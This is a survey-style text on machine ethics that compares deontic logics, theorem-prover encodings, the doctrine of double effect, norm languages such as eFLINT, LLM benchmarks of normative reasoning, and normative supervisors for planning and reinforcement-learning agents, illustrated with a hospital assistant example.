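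The case also uses very little utilitarianism. Bringsjord and colleagues call J a harsh utilitarian code, but none of its formulas mention the five people who need organs. J includes the duty to end life support, which a utilitarian calculation was supposed to establish. The outcome labels are deliberately not numbers, and they are never added up. An overseer who ranked outcomes by the number of lives saved could use the same method to select J.

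Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, re-encoded the case in SDL for a fast general-purpose prover called Hyper. They translated SDL into a description logic, a kind of logic programmers use to organise concepts, and then into clauses that Hyper accepts. To test O*, they added the claim that some ideal world lacks the best outcome and used Hyper to check whether all the statements could be true together. Hyper took 0.048 seconds to show that they could not, or about 2.6 seconds including part of the translation.

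That is fast, but the result is weaker than the original. It shows only that the best outcome occurs in every ideal world, while Bringsjord and colleagues' version, which assumes compliance, proves that it actually occurs. The translation also has no operator for an agent's choices, which Horty's logic was designed to represent. Since the translation still picks out O*, the case is a weak test of that logic.

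### Acting only on proof

Bringsjord and colleagues want robots to perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that people have chosen. They argue mainly that proof is a better basis for trust than testing, because it covers every case that satisfies its premises, while a robot that has passed every test can still fail in the next case. They also favour a style of proof that people can follow, so that overseers can check why a robot acted.

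To meet this demand, people have to formalise the ethical code, general truths about time and action, and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. Bringsjord and colleagues estimate that this would take no more than four million formulas. They think theorem provers can handle that many, although they accept that reasoning in more expressive logics is slower. If nobody can state the governing principles in clear English, they advise against using robots for life-or-death work.

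They also admit that their method does not yet cover what a robot should do after someone violates a duty. They illustrate the problem with Chisholm's four sentences, rewritten for a surgeon who fails to operate.

When the prover's result is inconclusive, the robot suspends its actions and consults people. This works badly for R2, which waits if it finds no proof that it may give H2 the drug, even though O* forbids delaying the drug. Requiring proof before every action assumes that inaction is safe, as did the default-deny rule that left the paramedic without an answer. A hospital would need to specify which treatments continue while the robot waits.

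A valid proof can rest on false premises. The robot arm that misjudged the position of its cube, for example, could reason correctly from its rules and still break them.

### The doctrine of double effect

Some permissible acts cause serious harm, so a ban on harm is too simple. The doctrine of double effect is a traditional principle, often used to justify self-defence, that sets conditions for causing harm in the course of doing good. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord first automated it in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017). Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, give these conditions:

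1. The act is not forbidden in itself.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount.
3. The agent intends only the good effects.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have had to act.

The second condition comes from consequentialism, while the first and fourth limit what an agent may do for a good result. R1's plan could meet the second, because it kills one person and saves five. But it fails the fourth, because killing H1 is how the other patients get their organs. Giving H2 a painkiller that also slows her breathing could pass, because the slower breathing is not what relieves her pain.

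Bringsjord and colleagues leave the fifth condition out of their formal version because it depends on what the agent would have preferred in other circumstances and is hard to compute.

They tested the doctrine in two simulations of software that controls guns. In one, the software locks an attacker's gun after proving that he must not fire it. In the other, it lets someone shoot the attacker to save four law enforcement officers. On a laptop, the prover took less than a second for the first case and three seconds for the second.

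These times cover only the proofs. The software also needs information about what people intend, which Bringsjord and colleagues list as a requirement. In a real car park, working out whether someone is drawing a gun to attack or to defend himself would probably be much harder than the proof.

The second simulation also depends on how the designer describes the shooting. If the attacker's death is what saves the officers, the harm is a means and the fourth condition fails. Defenders of the doctrine usually answer that stopping him is the means and his death is a side effect, but the designer has to build that distinction into the formulas.

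Bringsjord and colleagues derive the first simulation's ban on killing from a very broad rule, which forbids knowingly preventing another person from achieving a goal unless double effect permits it. Killing someone prevents her from achieving any of her future goals. But if Karli applies for a job knowing that she will beat Jan to it, she also prevents Jan from achieving a goal, and the software would have to use double effect to justify her application.

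### Duties learned from cases

Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson began with a utilitarian program called Jeremy. The user enters how much pleasure each action would bring each person and how likely that is, and the program picks the action with the highest total. Because such a program can recommend sacrificing one person for the benefit of many, they moved to W. D. Ross's prima facie duties. Ross left the weighing of duties to judgement, so their later programs learn how to weigh them from cases that ethicists have decided, using inductive logic programming, which finds general rules from examples.

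In one case, a patient refuses medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to tell an overseer. Hooker and Kim reconstruct the scores like this:

| | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The Andersons take "don't notify" as the correct answer, following two biomedical ethicists. Their program used cases like this one to learn when a care worker should challenge a patient's decision. The decision must be less than fully autonomous, and accepting it must involve either some harm or a severe loss of benefit.

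Hooker and Kim object that this method relies on moral intuition, which responds to irrelevant features of a situation. They cite evidence that professional ethicists do no better than other people. Where ethicists disagree, the program has nothing to learn from. Hooker and Kim also object to scoring autonomy. If a company could benefit ten thousand shareholders by having an innocent manager jailed, her autonomy would need a score of about −10,001 to protect her, but −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder.

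Their alternative defines a violation of autonomy as interference with somebody's action plan. Notifying the overseer doesn't stop the patient from doing anything she planned, so the system may do it without violating her autonomy. If notification would take away privileges she planned to use, the system needs her informed consent.

This definition is clearer than a score, but it handles the insurer's case badly. If the hospital gives the insurer a patient's diagnosis and this blocks none of her plans, then by this definition it has not violated her autonomy. The generalisation test might still rule out the disclosure, because patients would stop confiding in hospitals that always did this. But most people would say the hospital had already wronged this patient. To find such gaps, a designer has to consult the intuitions that Hooker and Kim hoped to avoid.

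### Testing rival logics in one prover

Each of these projects uses a different logic, which makes their results hard to compare. LogiKEy, a framework by Christoph Benzmüller and colleagues, lets designers define many logics inside higher-order logic, for which good provers already exist. LogiKEy treats a sentence as a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each possible world. An operator such as O is then a function that takes one sentence and returns another.

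The designer can enter SDL's truth condition for O, then replace it with the ranking approach's condition for O(p|q). The designer adjusts the rules to fit each operator but keeps the hospital's facts, and can run the same queries in the prover under both definitions.

*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) describes an example by Benzmüller and colleagues about European data protection law. If somebody has processed a European citizen's data unlawfully, the system derives that this was wrong and that the data ought to be erased. This is a good test for a deontic logic because the duty to erase follows a violation. A careless formalisation in SDL produces the same contradiction as Chisholm's sentences, and the prover can find it before anyone installs the rules.

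As Rautenbach and Keet point out, such a system can't determine whether a benefit outweighs a harm unless the designer adds a moral theory.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed 49 papers describing 48 machine ethics systems. Over half the papers contained no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios. The rest were split about equally between tests and formal proofs. The field had no benchmarks, and few papers included source code. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that a proof assumes the specification is correct, so even a system with a proof needs testing on a range of cases.

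### Which theory to encode

About half of the papers in that survey used a single type of moral theory, and about a quarter combined several. Rautenbach and Keet argue against relying on a single theory, because an agent that follows it will act against the views of many people it affects. They compare four theories on a version of the trolley problem in which a runaway train will kill five people unless the track system, acting for the railway company, diverts it towards one worker.

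| Theory | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | one death is better than five | divert |
| Egoism, for the company | one death costs the company less | divert |
| Divine command theory | diverting is direct killing | do not divert |
| Kantianism | diverting uses the worker as a mere means | do not divert |

The Kantian entry is open to dispute. Diverting the train would save the five even if the worker were not on the other track, so his death is not what saves them. For the same reason, diverting the train meets the fourth condition of double effect. Another designer could encode Kantianism differently and get the opposite verdict, so choosing a theory doesn't determine what the agent will do.

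Rautenbach and Keet propose storing a person's or company's moral theory in a small file, which the agent uses when it reasons on that party's behalf. This makes most sense when a decision mainly affects one person. In one of their cases, a care robot reasons on behalf of Mia, an injured alcoholic, when deciding whether to bring her more alcohol as she asks. A hospital assistant's decisions affect the patient, the GP and the insurer, so somebody would have to choose whose file to load. With an egoist file written for the insurer, the assistant would favour disclosing every diagnosis.

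Designers can also use different theories for different subjects. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello suggest a utilitarian code for painkiller doses and a duty-based one for mercy killing. Hooker and Kim instead apply their principles in order. An agent first discards plans that fail the generalisation or autonomy test, then chooses the remaining plan with the highest utility.

For the hospital, a fixed order seems better than a file for each user, because staff and patients can know in advance which considerations come first. But a fixed order can be rigid. If diverting the train violates the worker's autonomy, the agent must never divert it, however many people are on the other track.

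## Matching acts and written rules to logical terms

Whichever moral theory a designer encodes, its rules apply to acts such as informing, lying and breaking a promise. The hospital assistant's program instead calls functions like send(file, address), which passes bytes to a mail server, so something has to establish whether a given call counts as informing somebody.

The function's name doesn't show which act a call performs. A call to the same function informs the GP if the address is his, discloses a diagnosis if the address is the insurer's, and does both if the assistant copies the insurer in.

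Wiegel and van den Berg (2009) offer two ways to match acts to logical terms. The designer can fix the types of action in advance, or the agent can learn to classify actions from examples. Fixed types are easy to check because staff can read them before the assistant runs. For example, the designer might list every combination of function, recipient and kind of file that counts as informing. Some policy engines shorten such lists with class hierarchies, so that a rule about messages also covers e-mails.

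However, a list covers only what its writers thought of. Suppose the hospital connects the assistant to a calendar that the insurer can see. An entry reading "cardiology follow-up" reveals something about the patient's heart, but nobody has given the calendar function a type. A learned classifier might recognise the entry as a disclosure because it resembles earlier disclosures, but it will also make mistakes, and staff can't find them beforehand by reading through it.

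### A test for lying

Lying looks easier to detect because it depends on the agent's own beliefs. In the 2009 paper, agent a lies if it asserts p while believing that p is false (B_a ¬p). An assistant that keeps its beliefs in a database can check for this before sending each message.

Suppose the insurer asks about a patient's heart. Her ECG in March was normal, but a scan in May showed a narrowed artery. The assistant replies, "Her ECG in March was normal." It believes this, so the reply passes the test, although the insurer will probably conclude that her heart is healthy.

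A wider rule would forbid any message that the assistant expects to give the recipient a false belief. This rules out the misleading reply, but the assistant must then predict what the insurer will infer. The rule can also forbid too much. If the assistant declines every question about patients' hearts, the insurer may wrongly take a refusal to mean that a healthy patient is ill. An assistant that foresees this would have to answer the question to avoid deceiving the insurer.

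The test also misses guesses. If the records contain nothing about allergies and the assistant writes "no allergies", it has not asserted anything it believes to be false. Requiring it to assert only what it believes would fix this.

Silence passes the test because an agent that says nothing asserts nothing. That is usually right, but an insurer's form might have a box marked "Heart conditions (leave blank if none)". An assistant that leaves this box blank tells the insurer that the patient has no heart condition. It can detect a lie here only if its program contains a rule that a blank on this form means "none".

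### What counts as what

Philosophers call a rule of this kind a constitutive norm. Its usual form, which comes from John Searle, is "X counts as Y in context C". Obligations, permissions and prohibitions regulate acts, while constitutive norms determine which acts they apply to. A chain of them can lead from a raw event to a violation:

1. The assistant calls send(file 4471, address 12).
2. Address 12 belongs to the insurer, so the call counts as sending the file to the insurer.
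3. The file contains a diagnosis, so sending it to the insurer counts as disclosing the diagnosis.
4. The patient has not consented, so the disclosure counts as unauthorised.
5. The hospital forbids unauthorised disclosures, so the assistant has committed a violation.

Only the last step uses a prohibition. The earlier steps rely on an address book, a description of the file and a consent record, and an error in any of these can hide the violation.

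Constitutive norms can also make a duty easier to fulfil. The assistant cannot guarantee that the GP knows the diagnosis, so Horty's operator could not impose a duty to ensure that he does. If sending a report to the practice counts as informing the GP, the assistant can guarantee that it informs him. But sending an unreadable report would then count too, unless the designer adds a condition to exclude it.

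The hospital could remove the conflict over Dr Jansen, the GP who also advises the insurer, by deciding that a letter to his practice does not count as disclosure to the insurer. The assistant could then send the letter without breaking a rule. But Dr Jansen would still know the diagnosis when he worked for the insurer, so the new definition would not protect the patient.

### An auction in eFLINT

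eFLINT is a programming language for norms, which van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026) describe in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*. Their main example is an auction:

- Raising a hand is a physical action. If a bidder does it while an object is on display, the program also records a bid.
- A bid is permitted only if the object is on display and the price is higher than any previous bid.
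- When the auctioneer ends the bidding, the program gives the highest bidder a duty to pay.
- The bidder violates this duty if there is an undue delay in payment.

In eFLINT, the bid triggered by raising a hand can be a violation, but raising the hand can't. A prohibited act still takes effect, because the power to act is separate from permission. If the assistant sent the GP a report without permission, an eFLINT program could record both the violation and that the GP had been informed.

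The example leaves two important judgements to people. The program has a true-or-false entry for "undue delay" but doesn't define how many days are undue, so somebody has to decide whether a delay counts and enter the result. It also has no exception for a bidder who raises a hand to wave to a friend.

In a sample run, bidders raise their hands five times for a watch with a minimum price of 100. Each bid after the first adds a fixed increment, so the winner, Bob, owes 100 plus four increments. The code sets the increment to 20, for a total of 180, but the accompanying explanation gives 140, based on an increment of 10. The mistake is harmless here, but in a hospital the staff might approve the explanation while the assistant followed the code.

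Legal experts can fill in frames in FLINT, a related language, instead of writing eFLINT themselves. Each frame has fields for who acts, who is affected, and what the act creates or ends. One frame covers assisting at a marriage, which ends a "marriage attempt" and creates a "valid marriage". Software can translate this frame directly into runnable code, but the code has only one true-or-false entry for "valid marriage", so it can't represent several couples. A programmer must either assume that each case involves one couple or make the program record who married whom.

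According to van Binsbergen and colleagues, three steps lead from a law to a verdict. Interpretation determines what the law means, qualification determines which of its terms fit the facts, and assessment applies the interpreted law to those facts. eFLINT automates assessment, but interpretation and qualification remain subjective, require legal expertise and may end up in court. Partly for this reason, they think no system can prevent every violation by design, so a system also needs ways to respond to violations, such as penalties or compensation.

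### Can language models do the matching?

Large language models might take over some of this work. A model could read the hospital's policy and an outgoing message, then judge whether the message is a disclosure. Researchers also use these models to extract norms for agents that learn.

A model can fail at this in three ways. It can misread the rule, for example by treating advice as a duty. It can misclassify the act, for example by treating the cardiology entry as mere scheduling. Or it can get both right and still draw the wrong conclusion.

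Language models can read a duty into an everyday sentence because it contains a word such as "must". Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that expressed no duty. They then asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and five open models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Exaone families whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers rose from 2% to 98%. The added words affected people less. Their average rating of how obligatory the sentences were rose from 1.9 to 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

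The wording of the question partly explains this result, since a sentence with "must" is arguably deontic even if nobody has the duty it describes. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence mandated compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models almost never answered "yes" for the everyday sentences, with or without the added words, but other models still showed the bias.

Missing a duty may matter more to a hospital than seeing one that isn't there. In one set of sentences that all involved duties, GPT-4o recognised the duty in only 6% of those without a deontic keyword. Hospital policies often state duties this way, as in "The GP receives a copy within 24 hours."

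Better prompts can reduce the bias. When given four solved examples and told to explain their reasoning, models judged an average of 28% of the everyday sentences with added keywords to be obligations, down from 88%. In 110 scenarios where somebody could not fulfil a duty, the keywords had no consistent effect on whether models judged that the person still had to comply.

Language models sometimes draw the wrong conclusion about duties. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 on 640 problems with one premise and 480 with two. Without examples, GPT-4o scored 84% on the one-premise problems and 78% on the two-premise problems. With one solved example for each pattern of inference, it scored 97% and 92%.

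Without examples, GPT-4o accepted the step from "obligatory" to "permitted" in only 57% of cases, but it always accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". At least some of these errors concern wording rather than logic, because some problems expressed permission as "you can choose to". GPT-4o denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health", because a choice suggests that you may also refrain, which is a reasonable reading of the English.

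Ross's paradox also makes the scores harder to interpret. Ozeki and colleagues mark a model wrong if it infers "You must pay your taxes or evade them" from "You must pay your taxes", although SDL allows the inference. One of their solved examples is Ross's original example about a letter, and they warn that solved examples may improve scores through superficial pattern matching.

The content of a rule also affected the answers. On the one-premise problems, GPT-4o scored 94% when the content agreed with common sense and 72% when it did not. An assistant that uses such a model could therefore reason less reliably about rules that seem strange, even if the hospital has good reasons for them.

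*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can pick out the cases that could reveal a violation. It used the selection task, an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. One rule is "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", and four cards show "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". The correct cards to turn over are "blood" and "no gloves", because only these could reveal a violation. An auditor deciding which log entries to open faces the same problem.

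The test had 80 problems about duties and 80 about arbitrary pairings of letters and numbers, a version that fewer than 10% of people usually solve. Without examples, the results on duties were:

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning) | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 14B (reasoning) | 97.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% |
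| Gemma 3 12B | 58.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.5% |

"Reasoning" here means that a model's developers trained it to work through a problem before answering. Every model did 5 to 45 percentage points better on duties than on arbitrary rules.

The errors on duties mostly fit matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards named in the rule and ignore the word "not". For rules of the form "if p, then must q", gpt-oss-20b picked the correct second card, "not q", in 55% of cases. For "if p, then must not q", the correct card is "q", which the rule names, and the model picked it in 95% of cases.

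### Adding a solver

These tests use short, artificial problems, whereas *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) has 6,232 tasks based on US federal tax law, airline baggage policies, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task supplies the relevant rules and the facts of a case. The model either answers directly or translates the rules and facts into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, for a solver to run.

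They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, along with three coding models, GPT-5.2-Codex, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-Coder-480B. On the hardest tasks, they report best results of 44.4% for calculating tax (SARA Numeric) and 46.6 macro-F1 for housing law, though their detailed tables contain slightly higher scores of 45.8% and 46.8. Macro-F1 averages a model's performance on the "yes" and "no" cases, and random guessing scores about 50 if the two are equally common.

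These scores are low partly because Dou and colleagues selected hard tasks. They ran o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the whole collection and kept tasks that at least one of them had failed, after people removed the ambiguous ones. The hard tax set has only 35 cases, so the margin of error on 44.4% is about 16 points either way. Developers have since released stronger models, and these scores don't establish how well those would do. Newer models aren't necessarily better at this, since GPT-5.1's best score was higher than GPT-5.2's in four of the five task sets.

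The types of error are more informative. Dou and colleagues examined hard cases where GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 wrote a wrong or unusable program on every attempt, even with solved examples:

| Task | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong calculation | Programming bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 31% | 42% | 22% | 6% |
| Housing law | 97% | none | none | 3% |
| Baggage fees | none | none | 100% | none |

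"Wrong rule" corresponds to misreading the rule, and "wrong facts" includes misclassification, such as giving a taxpayer the wrong filing status. A solver prevents neither, because it uses whatever rules and facts the program contains. It does prevent the third failure, wrong inference from a correct reading, as long as the model has translated that reading correctly. If the translation is wrong, Prolog correctly runs a program that computes the wrong thing, as in the calculation errors.

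On the hard baggage-fee cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6% when it answered directly, 6% when it wrote Prolog without examples, and 86% when it wrote Prolog after seeing solved examples. The baggage rules are the same in every case, so much of the gain probably came from the example programs, which showed how to read the rules, rather than from the solver. On yes-or-no tax questions, the same model did best without Prolog, scoring 70 macro-F1 compared with 44 when it wrote Prolog without examples.

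In the hospital example, a solver would therefore help little if the model classified the cardiology calendar entry as scheduling. Staff should approve the general "counts as" rules before the assistant uses them. The assistant should also log how the model classified each message, so that an auditor can check the classification as well as the proof.

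## Building the rules into an agent that plans or learns

After an assistant classifies a message as a disclosure, it still has to use that classification to decide what to do. In their 2009 design, Wiegel and van den Berg assign this decision to JACK, the BDI toolkit that Wiegel had used for SophoLab. When an event arrives, a JACK agent selects a plan from its library.

### One decision in JACK

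Suppose a blood test result comes in and the assistant forms the belief that a patient's condition has changed. The new belief triggers an event. JACK gathers the relevant plans, those declared in code to handle this type of event, and evaluates each plan's context condition, a logical test that can query the agent's stored beliefs and norms.

| Plan | Context condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail the report to the GP | secure address on file, no ban on telling the GP | passes |
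| Post the report to the GP | postal address on file, no ban on telling the GP | passes |
| Send the report to everyone on the contact list | no ban on telling anyone on the list | fails, because the insurer is on the list |
| File the result and stop | no duty to tell anyone | fails, because the GP must be told |

The designer can rank the two surviving plans by their order in the code or by a precedence number. The designer can also write another plan that compares the two and, for example, prefers e-mail when the result is urgent.

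A prohibition enters this process through the context conditions, where it removes plans that would otherwise be available. A positive duty has to start the process, so the designer turns the duty's condition into an event and the required act into a plan.

Programming mistakes therefore affect bans and duties differently. If a programmer forgets to check the ban in one plan, the assistant may leak a diagnosis. If nobody defines the event that triggers the duty to inform the GP, the assistant never considers doing so, even though the duty is in its table of norms. A duty to report within 24 hours also needs a timer to trigger an event before the deadline.

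JACK checks the context condition before the plan starts, which can be too early. If a plan waits two hours for a doctor's signature, the patient may withdraw her consent in the meantime. The designer should repeat the check just before the step that sends the letter.

### When no plan is left

If every plan fails its test, the agent does nothing. This is right when the insurer asks for a diagnosis. But if the patient's GP is Dr Jansen, who also advises the insurer, the ban on disclosure blocks both the e-mail and the letter. The assistant then selects no plan and so breaks its duty to inform him.

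The program can distinguish these cases by what triggered the event. An empty plan set amounts to a refusal after an outside request, but to a violation after an event that a duty triggered. The assistant should log the violation.

The designer could ensure that the set is never empty by adding a fallback plan that alerts a member of staff, ranked last and with no context condition. Nothing checks this plan against the norms, so its message must be harmless in every case. For instance, it should not show the diagnosis on a shared screen.

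### Ordering duties and desires

Jan Broersen, Mehdi Dastani, Leendert van der Torre and colleagues proposed the BOID architecture in 2001. The name stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. BOID sets the balance between duties and the agent's own goals in one place, whereas in JACK that balance is spread over many context conditions and rankings.

Each of these four components contains rules of the form "if a, then x". The agent starts from its observations and looks for a rule whose condition holds and whose conclusion contradicts nothing it has already accepted. It adds that conclusion and repeats this until no rule applies. If several rules could apply, the order of the components determines which one the agent applies first, and that rule's conclusion can block the others.

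Suppose the assistant has a desire to answer every request and an obligation not to answer the insurer. If obligations come before desires, it accepts "do not answer", which blocks the desire. Broersen and colleagues call such an agent social. If desires come first, the assistant answers the insurer, and they call it selfish.

An agent that puts its intentions before its obligations will carry out yesterday's plan to send a report to a specialist even if the patient objected this morning. Beliefs normally come first, to prevent wishful thinking. An agent that put its desires before its beliefs might treat a letter as delivered because it wanted the letter delivered, even though it believed the mail server was down.

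Staff can read such an order much more easily than a library of plans. But because it ranks whole components, a social agent's duty to number the pages of a report overrides its desire to get the report out before an operation. To prevent this, the designer would have to rank individual rules as well.

### Choosing the least unethical plan

In an emergency, every available plan may break an important rule. In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Louise Dennis and Marija Slavkovik describe agents called ETHAN, which they designed with Michael Fisher and Matt Webster for such cases. The designers assume that the agent's usual plans are ethical in normal operation. In exceptional circumstances, such as when an unmanned aircraft runs low on fuel, a separate planner proposes new plans and labels each one with the ethical concerns it violates. The agent prefers plans that violate less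 serious concerns. If two plans violate equally serious concerns, it picks the one with fewer violations.

Suppose the policy ranks injuring people as worst, damaging property second and breaking aviation rules third. Landing in a field full of walkers risks injuring people, and landing in an empty greenhouse damages property. Landing on a closed motorway breaks several aviation rules but harms nobody. The agent lands on the motorway, however many aviation rules this breaks. But under Engesser and Ciabattoni's weighted norms, enough minor violations could outweigh a serious one.

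Dennis and her co-designers verified the agent by model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of a model. They replaced the planner with a component that produced plans with arbitrary labels, so the checker covered every combination of concerns. This showed that the agent selected a plan only if all the alternatives carried labels for more serious concerns.

This proof covers only the selection step. It takes the ranking as given, so an agent that ranked damage to its own wings as worse than injury to walkers would pass the same check. It also assumes that the labels are correct, so if the planner doesn't detect the walkers, the agent can land among them while still following its policy.

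Dennis and Slavkovik report another case in which verification results depended heavily on the model. Researchers verified a robot that simulates its own actions and those of people to prevent harm. They calculated how likely the robot was to rescue a person on a five-by-five grid. The results differed greatly from those of physical experiments, largely because the model's environment was unlike the laboratory.

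### A supervisor for a learning agent

A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually learns to estimate the total reward that each action leads to in each state. The result is a policy, which specifies what to do in every state. The learner has no library of plans whose context conditions could hold the norms, so the designer has to put them somewhere else.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues put them in a separate module called a normative supervisor. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, explains how it handles each decision:

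1. It labels the current state with facts, such as the positions of nearby objects.
2. It translates these facts and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, in which stronger rules and exceptions can override a rule.
3. It adds rules under which each action excludes all the others, so that a duty to do one action forbids the rest.
4. A theorem prover works out which actions are forbidden.
5. The learner picks the action with the highest estimated reward from those that remain.

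If every action is forbidden, the supervisor scores each action by how much of the norm system it violates and passes on only the least bad, so the agent always has an action to take. The supervisor doesn't have to predict how the environment will change, because it needs only the labels for the current state.

The standard test is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats food pellets while avoiding ghosts. A "power pellet" lets the player eat ghosts for a while, which earns extra points. In the "vegan" version, the norms forbid eating ghosts, so the agent has to give up those points to comply.

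Neufeld derives the ban from a general duty to be benevolent, using the kind of "counts as" rules described in the previous section. Eating a person counts as not being benevolent, and eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person. Moving into a cell with an edible ghost counts as eating it. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) describes a supervisor built on a different reasoner. Because a ghost can also run into Pac-Man, the paper includes a ban on stopping where this could happen.

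### What happened in Pac-Man

Neufeld used a grid of five by three cells with one ghost. Agents received 500 points for winning, −500 for losing and 200 for eating the ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games.

In some runs, the supervisor was also used to train the learner, giving it a penalty for every action that the theorem prover could show to be forbidden. The learner estimated future points and future penalties separately, and Neufeld tried two ways of combining the estimates. One was a weighted sum. The other picked the actions with the lowest estimated penalties and used points only to break ties. The two methods gave identical results.

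| Trained with penalties? | Supervisor during test games? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| yes | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| no | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| yes | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Filtering alone stopped the agent eating ghosts but made it play badly. It had learned to play assuming it could eat them, and the supervisor removed that option only when a ghost was already in its way. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that learns a road is private only when it gets there and has to turn back, although it could have taken another route from the start.

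Training alone hardly affected the score, but the agent still ate a ghost about once every seven games. In theory, both training methods lead to a policy with the fewest possible violations. The supervised agents complied almost completely, so the trained agents had evidently not learned such a policy.

The combination worked best. It scored slightly higher than the agent without norms, but this doesn't show that an agent can comply without lowering its score. A win and a loss differ by about 1,000 points, so a gap of seven points over 1,000 games could easily be chance.

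The one ghost that the combined agent ate also shows a limit of filtering. Pac-Man collided with it at the moment he ate the power pellet. The supervisor permitted the move because the ghost was not yet edible at the time of the check.

### Constraining a whole policy

A designer can also require the policy as a whole to satisfy a norm. Makarova and Abbas (2025) do this in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using expected act utilitarianism, a version of STIT logic that includes probabilities, which Horty's ranking of choices ignored. In this logic, an action is optimal if no other action has a higher expected value, and an agent ought to bring about whatever results from acting optimally.

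The duty itself can also include a probability. The hospital could require at least a 99% probability that the insurer never gets the diagnosis. This would stop the assistant from giving the file to a billing agent that forwards half its mail to the insurer. A ban on *seeing to it* that the insurer knows would allow the assistant to do so.

Makarova and Abbas keep such duties separate from the agent's reward. Their example is a home care robot that earns more reward for finishing its tasks sooner. On most days breakfast should follow the shower, medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days, and the robot may let the person linger over her coffee. These requirements and permissions are much easier to state as rules than as rewards.

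This separation causes a conceptual difficulty, which they acknowledge. In STIT logics of this kind, duties come from the values of outcomes, but here the designer states the duty directly and nobody specifies the values that are supposed to justify it. Specifying them would require a criterion for which histories are best, and that criterion would amount to restating the duty.

Makarova and Abbas's algorithm starts with a policy that satisfies the constraint and improves it one state at a time. For each action available in a state, it calculates the probability of satisfying the constraint if the agent takes that action. It discards actions whose probability is below the required threshold and switches to the best remaining action if that increases the reward. They offer a proof that the policy satisfies the constraint throughout and that the process stops when no single permitted switch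 would improve it.

The proof has a gap because the algorithm checks the threshold from the state where the switch happens, but the constraint applies from the start. Suppose a report must reach the GP with a probability of at least 40%. It has a 50% chance of reaching the mail room, and the policy then takes a route that always delivers it. The overall probability is 50%, so the policy complies. A faster route from the mail room delivers only half the reports but earns more reward. The algorithm switches to it because 50% is above the threshold, and the overall probability falls to 25%, which violates the constraint. Recalculating the probability from the start before accepting each switch would fix this.

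Even a correct version may return a poor policy. Makarova and Abbas tested the algorithm on two small problems where they could find the best policy by trying every possibility. With four states and a simple target to reach, it found the best policy, worth 71.05. With six states, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best was worth 78.71. Adding random switches helped it move past such policies. But when the robot also had to avoid a hazard on the way to its goal, the best setting found the optimal policy in only 42 of 100 runs.

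### From stakeholders' norms to a trained taxi

Stakeholders may disagree about when a norm applies. Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO pipeline builds these disagreements into an agent's training. His algorithm for extracting exceptions from data can supply the arguments in these disagreements. The next stage represents each stakeholder by an "avatar", a set of rules that produces arguments about the agent's latest action.

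In his example, a self-driving taxi stops on the road, where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company's avatar produces an exception for taxis. The police avatar defeats this exception because there is a car park within 40 metres. The ban therefore still applies, and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

The learner keeps separate estimates of reward and violations, as in Neufeld's work. Alcaraz illustrates its choice with a taxi that has to pick up a nearby customer in a city with a speed limit of 50 km/h:

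| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the car park at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi first discards the two actions that involve a violation, then picks the better of the remaining two, driving at 50. Alcaraz advises against subtracting a penalty from the reward instead, because a large enough reward would then make any violation worthwhile.

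After training, the company can remove the avatars from the taxi, which keeps the stakeholders' private rules secret. Investigators could reconnect the avatars after an accident to find out which norms applied at the time.

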